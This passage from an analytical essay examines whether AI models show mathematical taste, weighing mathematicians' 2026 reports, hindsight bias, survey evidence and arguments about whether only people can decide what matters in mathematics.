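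The successes are alike too. Pixton got one observation from a model, Litt got one improved step and Rajagopal got one new kind of set. In each case, somebody had already chosen the problem and set up most of the argument. This is good evidence that models can have useful local ideas, but it doesn't show whether they could have chosen the problem, and few of these mathematicians report asking them to.

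Agreement about theory building is weaker evidence because mathematicians read each other's essays. Idrissi, for example, cites Thurston, Bessis and Tao on the difference between proving theorems and understanding. Mathematicians who share this vocabulary may notice the same thing missing from models because they have all learned to look for it.

### Links that surprised the experts

After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Roman Sauer, a mathematician who studies geometry and groups, described his reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace a smooth space with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems used the trick and cited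 both papers. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems were as far apart as they could be.

Sauer's is the strongest report of an unexpected link, because he knew the trick better than anyone and had been looking for unexpected uses for it. The model didn't invent the trick, but he was stunned by where it worked. He concluded that mathematicians should not defend themselves by falling back on whatever qualities they currently regard as human.

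Other praise is less about ideas. Alex Kontorovich said the October work would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). He was rating the importance of the result, which the people who posed the question largely determined. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour with little or no human help. This matches Gowers's experience in May, but it also describes theorems rather than concepts.

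The mathematicians also saw different samples. Anyone who gives ChatGPT a research problem sees every failure, while readers of the October release saw results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). So Sauer, who was astonished, and Pixton, who was disappointed, could both be describing the same system accurately. A system that has a brilliant idea on one problem in eleven would look brilliant in the release, but could easily seem unhelpful to someone who tried it on five problems.

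### Why solved problems look easy

Gowers noticed that experts are often amazed by a machine proof and later decide that a small hint would have been enough to find it. The later view is better informed, because finding the precedents for an argument takes time, and Gowers had already remarked in May that clever-looking machine arguments often turn out to have them. But the later view is also open to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict. Those he told how it ended judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

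A proof is especially easy to misjudge in hindsight because it shows only the path that worked. Suppose a problem takes six steps with ten options at each, so there are a million paths. A hint that gives away two steps leaves 10,000. A specialist who could manage the rest has shown only that the remaining search was feasible, and finding the two hinted steps may have been most of the difficulty. A schoolchild who is told to count the bridges at each piece of land can probably finish Euler's argument about Königsberg.

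A precedent for a tool also doesn't show how hard it was to see that the tool would apply. Sauer had the tool for years without seeing these two uses. Rajagopal's account is particularly useful because he had been thinking about how to build such sets before the model answered. He admits that he has good intuition for the new sets "in hindsight", but he remembers not knowing whether they could exist, so he still calls the idea ingenious.

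People can change their opinion of a question as well as of its answer. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the October list contained almost all the major open problems in his field. On the same day, some people were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. They may have been right, since any long list contains some minor problems. But if people judge a problem's importance after a machine has solved it, their judgement is not a reliable measure of the machine's taste or the mathematician's.

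Experts could reduce the bias by writing down, before they see a solution, how important they think the problem is and which approaches they would try. If they then called human proofs routine as often as machine proofs in a blind comparison, the label would be weak evidence of any difference between the two.

### Who gives evidence, and when

In May, Etingof (2026) observed in advice to beginners that mathematicians' attitudes to AI range from boycott to jubilation. Those who boycott the models have no sessions to report, and enthusiasts probably learn to use them better. Some mathematicians who report on the models also got their access from the companies. OpenAI's most capable models cost $200 a month, and Gowers says he was fortunate to be given access to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

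The most striking accounts of models' ideas come from people with a direct interest, such as Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and credits Claude with suggesting the long chain of lifts in the Riemann proof. He was the only person present. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a conversation published by the investment firm a16z, Litt says that models still struggle with intuition, theory building and finding the right questions. His view deserves more weight because it goes against the publisher's interest.

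In October, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that respondents' top two reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. More than half said they would rather leave than do only "proof digestion", the work of explaining and organising what machines have proved.

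One respondent compared a machine proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Anyone can cross it safely, but someone who has never been down in the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. Thurston made the same point about his own papers on foliations, which he wrote without help from machines.

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of respondents disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy". These answers are better evidence of the respondents' attitudes than of what the models can do. People who feel this way have a motive to find machine proofs unilluminating, though they may also be right. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely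 to answer it.

Mathematicians' mood about AI varies between samples. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia in the summer were optimistic. Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) asks respondents about their position in the profession and the economy, which could help explain such differences, but Hagen warns that it is not a rigorous survey.

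Mathematicians' reports also go out of date quickly. In March, an early-career mathematician guessed in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that models might match many doctoral theses by 2030. Two months later, Gowers got a thesis chapter from a model. On 1 September, a16z (2026) quoted Litt as saying that models did not produce long, complicated proofs because they could not yet check them. Less than three months later, Alpöge and Claude released a 17-million-line proof. Litt may have been right about models working in ordinary prose, since Lean checked that proof. Gowers and Litt were describing models older than GPT-6, so their complaints may no longer hold for the newest ones.

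In February the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", as Computational Complexity (2026) reported. If Rajagopal is right about the sets, a model produced a new idea within three months. Hairer's remark about concepts has held up longer. Gowers, Litt, Pixton and Idrissi have all used models extensively, and none describes getting a definition from one that changed how they think about their subject.

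## Whether people alone can decide what matters in mathematics

A newer model may well supply such a definition. Some mathematicians think this wouldn't show that the model has taste, because a definition or theorem matters only if people decide that it does. If they are right, no experiment could show that a machine has taste.

### Braverman's argument

The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, writes that mathematicians used to leave much of their judgement to a scoreboard, on which a lemma mattered if it brought a well-known goal closer or overcame a notorious obstacle. Machines can now overcome such obstacles on demand, so he thinks mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research. Braverman considers this part of the job, though outsiders may call it moving the goalposts. He argues that if someone invented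 alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day.

His case against letting machines decide can be laid out in five steps:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| All true theorems are equally true, so truth can't make one more important than another. | Fact |
| Most theorems have no direct practical use, so practical use can't explain their importance either. | Fact |
| The importance of a theorem therefore comes from the value people assign to it. | Fact, but open to dispute |
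| What matters to a community is for that community to decide. | Authority |
| A machine therefore can't decide what matters to mathematicians, however good its suggestions. | Authority |

Braverman's conclusion implies that no experiment could give a machine the authority to decide what matters in mathematics, though he doesn't discuss experiments. He accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics.

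The weak point is the claim that importance comes only from the value people assign. A theorem with no practical use can still be useful within mathematics by shortening hundreds of other proofs, and people don't assign it that property. People do choose their goals, and someone who doesn't care about walks, or anything else Euler's concept of degree helps with, has no reason to value the concept. But once people have a goal, which concepts help them reach it is a matter of fact that a judge can get right or wrong.

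If alchemy worked, gold would become cheap, but it would still conduct electricity and resist tarnish, and electronics makers would probably use more of it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly predicts that work machines do easily will lose its value, at least when hiring committees compare candidates. A theorem would then be weaker evidence of its author's ability, but no less useful in other proofs.

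The claims about authority are harder to dispute. Predicting mathematicians' judgements perfectly would not give a model a say in what matters in mathematics, just as predicting an election perfectly does not give a pollster a vote in it.

But it isn't clear who should decide. Braverman describes mathematicians who care most about understanding, competition, joy, education or applications, and wants the community to work out how to combine these aims. Baker doubts that mathematicians agree on why they value what they do, or on what they offer society. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh expects reasoning machines to change what mathematics is, and thinks mathematicians must renegotiate this with one another and with the public.

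### Theorems as a trace of understanding

Others give people the central role because they think, as Thurston did, that the product of mathematics is human understanding. Bessis argued in April that theorems were only ever a proxy for that understanding. Mathematicians rewarded theorems because it is easier to agree on whether a theorem is proved than on whether a concept is deep. For a long time, a solved conjecture was good evidence of a new idea, because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing concepts.

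David Bessis got more credit for proving a theorem than for the definitions behind the proof. Solving a classical conjecture permanently raised his standing, although he never submitted the preprint containing the crucial definition to a journal. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. A machine that proves theorems without forming concepts separates the two achievements. Bessis thinks machines may come to dominate problem solving long before they are adequate at building concepts.

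In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, an arithmetic geometer at Kyoto University, describes theorems, proofs and counterexamples as the "residue" of mathematical work. He describes the work itself as a loop in which mathematicians use their understanding to decide where to look, and gain new understanding by looking. Machines have become very good at one part of this loop, turning investigations into results.

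Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, fears that mathematicians will survive only as labellers who tell machines which results are beautiful. Collas uses the loop to argue that this arrangement would fail, because people who stop investigating lose their sense of where to look. Braverman likewise says that a community is a credible judge only if plenty of its members are doing mathematics. This is plausible, but Collas offers no measurements, and restaurant critics can judge food well without cooking professionally. One could test the claim by following mathematicians who stop proving theorems and checking whether they get worse at predicting which new results others will use.

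He concedes that he knows of nothing that prevents a machine from proposing its own definitions, but he says somebody must still recognise which choices are good, and that this recognition is what is scarce. He also stipulates at the start that "understanding" means human understanding, and sets aside whether a machine could have any. His conclusion that a machine's proof adds nothing to what the field understands therefore follows partly from this definition. His argument is a reasonable account of what mathematicians should care about, but it can't establish what machines are unable to do.

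Etingof and Gerovitch, at MIT, make a more practical case for human judgement. They want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture", in which standing depends on priority and publications, and to treat judgement, vision, deep understanding and communication as their main work. Hiring committees would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, because a paper no longer shows what its author can do.

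They expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and rank questions even if human help stops making much difference to research, though they admit that AI may eventually do this better too. In that case, their argument rests on what mathematics does for people. They list four functions: discovering truths, supplying tools for applications, being part of human culture, and developing people's minds. A machine could perform the first two. It can help with the others, but a student learns to reason only by doing some of the reasoning.

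### Predicting, having and setting a standard

The pollster's position shows why it helps to distinguish predicting a standard of importance from having or setting one. Predicting a standard means forecasting what people will judge important. Gangloff's weighted sum does this fairly well for theorems, partly because the groups he studied find theorems interesting for mostly the same reasons, but it doesn't select anything to work on.

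A mathematician has a standard for what matters if she uses it to choose her own questions and definitions, including where there is no consensus to copy. The standard is good if those choices prove worth building on. She sets a standard if other people start to judge by it. Hilbert's standard was good, because the problems he listed in 1900 led to new fields. He also set a standard, because the problems became famous partly for being on his list.

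Experiments can test for all of this except the right to set a standard. The later history of Hilbert's problems was enough to credit him with taste, without anyone examining his mind. A model whose choices turned out as well as his, or that reliably anticipated or changed what people found important, would have taste in every sense that can be tested. Someone who still refused to call this taste would be using the word to mean membership of a community. Braverman's argument therefore shows at most that taste wouldn't entitle a machine to the final say on what matters, not that machines can't have taste.

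The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, also treats deciding what matters in mathematics as a question of ability. He expects some deep work to remain for people until AI learns which questions to ask and how to invent new fields. If AI can learn these skills, people can test whether it has them.

Collas objects that a model trained to rank mathematics learns an existing proxy for quality, whereas mathematicians value notions that others can build on, and nobody knows which those are at the time of ranking. But human experts don't know either, and a model can learn from the same history as they do. Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that models aren't rivals because they are a cultural technology through which people draw on what others have accumulated, so a good idea from a model should make mathematicians proud.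 But human taste also comes from what others have accumulated, so this doesn't show that a model lacks taste.

### Knowledge for the public

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks his colleagues often confuse the purpose of mathematics with their own interests. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he criticises proposals to reserve some problems for people or to ban AI-assisted mathematics. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI, but who insist that what matters is the understanding they gain from experiments. If mathematical problems have no value to the public, he argues, it is hard to see why the public should support the work. If they do have value, keeping AI away from them is against the public interest. He wants mathematicians to add to public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

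This is a strong argument against bans, but Braverman, Bessis and Collas don't propose any. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) points out that anyone who uses a theorem has to know what its hypotheses mean and when they hold, and compares a result that nobody understands to a sealed box. Juhász mostly avoids this problem because he defends proofs that people can read, study and generalise. The remaining dispute is whether it is valuable for people to find results themselves when they could learn them from a machine.

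He also notes that many mathematicians used to see theory building as a means to an end. He says people began to describe problems as just proxies for theories only after machines became so good at solving problems. Bessis can reply that he quoted Thurston making this point in a book he wrote five years ago. The timing may help explain why the view became popular, but it doesn't show whether the view is right. Juhász adds that AI's weakness at theory building "might soon change", which is a problem for any defence of people's role that relies on what machines can't yet do. Braverman's defence is safer because it doesn't depend on ability.

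### Concepts that turn up in unrelated places

The same concept sometimes proves valuable in fields that had no contact, which would be surprising if people alone decided what was important. While writing up what he considers his most creative idea, a way of subdividing certain algebraic structures, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction from algebraic K-theory, a quite different branch of mathematics. He accepts that there is "an objective dimension to mathematical subjectivity", and gives the example of calculus, whose importance was clear to the contemporaries of Newton and Leibniz.

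Making many other things easier is a better sign of a concept's importance than being found twice. Colton's program and two mathematicians independently arrived at the refactorable numbers, but these have remained a minor topic. Some kinds of importance do depend on people, though. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* contrasts universal measures with others, such as how long a theorem has resisted proof and how surprising it is, which depends on what people know at the time.

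Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose an experiment to separate the two. They would build many isolated communities of AI agents with different starting concepts, memories, rules of reasoning and ways of cooperating, and let each develop its own mathematics. Concepts that kept appearing despite these differences would be "conceptual attractors". They would also compare similar communities with and without a given concept, to see whether the concept made later goals easier to reach.

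Suppose 80 out of 100 communities reach some goal, such as explaining a pattern in finite graphs. Of those 80, 50 have developed a version of a certain concept, 10 have not, and 20 are unclear because their mathematics is too hard to translate. The concept appears in 83% of the 60 clear cases, but the true figure for all 80 could be anywhere from 63% to 88%, so Hadari and Koberda want researchers to report the unclear cases as well.

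Hadari and Koberda suggest training the agents only on material from before a certain date to keep them from just remembering concepts, though they acknowledge later information could still leak in. Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only which concepts help with the goals the experimenters set.

### A definition from a machine

In 1801, Carl Friedrich Gauss called two whole numbers congruent modulo *m* if *m* divides their difference. Suppose nobody had thought of this and a model proposed it today.

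One way to check whether 2⁵⁰ + 3 is divisible by 7 is to calculate 1,125,899,906,842,627 and do the long division. The definition of congruence allows another way. One first proves that congruent numbers can replace each other in sums and products, which takes a line or two, because if *m* divides *a* − *b*, it also divides (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) and *ac* − *bc*. Now 2³ = 8 is congruent to 1 modulo 7, so 2⁴⁸ = 8¹⁶ is also congruent to 1. Then 2⁵⁰ = 4 × 2⁴⁸ is congruent to 4, and 4 + 3 = 7, so 2⁵⁰ + 3 is divisible by 7. The same argument works for 2^5,000,000 + 3, which has about 1.5 million digits. When mathematicians adopt the definition, their proofs about divisibility get shorter.

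Braverman could welcome all this and still say that the model only made a suggestion, which became important when people chose to value it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* similarly holds that machines can propose definitions but a community decides which ones to use, teach and build on. Collas would add that the definition became part of mathematical understanding only as people worked through it and made it their own. Bessis would have to give the machine more credit, because he considers finding the right definitions to be the hard and valuable part.

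Those who think importance is partly objective would say that mathematicians discovered the definition's value, since it could have shortened the same proofs even if nobody had noticed. For Juhász, the public has gained a useful idea, and it matters little who came up with it.

People could agree on these events and still disagree about who had taste, partly because the story leaves out what else the model proposed. If the model proposed 10,000 definitions and mathematicians picked out this one, most of the taste was theirs. If it proposed only this one, or ranked it first for the right reasons, the taste was largely the model's. A record of the model's proposals would show which of these happened.

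If people in the story ignored the definition but other machines used it to shorten their proofs, Braverman would say that the definition doesn't matter to mathematicians, while a believer in objective importance would say that mathematicians are missing something. People might instead adopt a useless definition because the model recommends it warmly. If importance depends only on people's approval, the model has then made a useless definition important. Braverman could reply that people can fail by their own standards, and he does warn against deferring blindly to machines. But if so, approval can be mistaken, and importance must depend on something besides approval.

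### Evidence and choice

Evidence can settle whether a concept shortens proofs, whether it appears in independently developed mathematics, whether a model can identify such concepts in advance, and whether people's judgement declines when they stop proving theorems, but not what mathematics is for, whose understanding counts or who should have the final say.

Hadari and Koberda imagine a future in which the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond people, even with AI's help. They still think people should do mathematics, but they know of no value-free proof that it is good in itself for people to govern their own inquiries. Their argument starts from three moral commitments: that human flourishing is an end in itself, that intellectual life is part of it, and that people owe future generations the chance to take part. An experiment could test whether abandoning mathematics makes people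 worse at reasoning, but it couldn't refute someone who rejected one of these commitments.

Institutions are already choosing whether to leave these judgments to people. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that responsibility for judging a result's value "has to remain human". A community can adopt this rule even if machines judge better, but it would then sometimes spend years on questions that it later wished it had left alone. Evidence could show how often that happened, but the people affected, including the public that funds the research, should decide whether the rule is worth those lost years.
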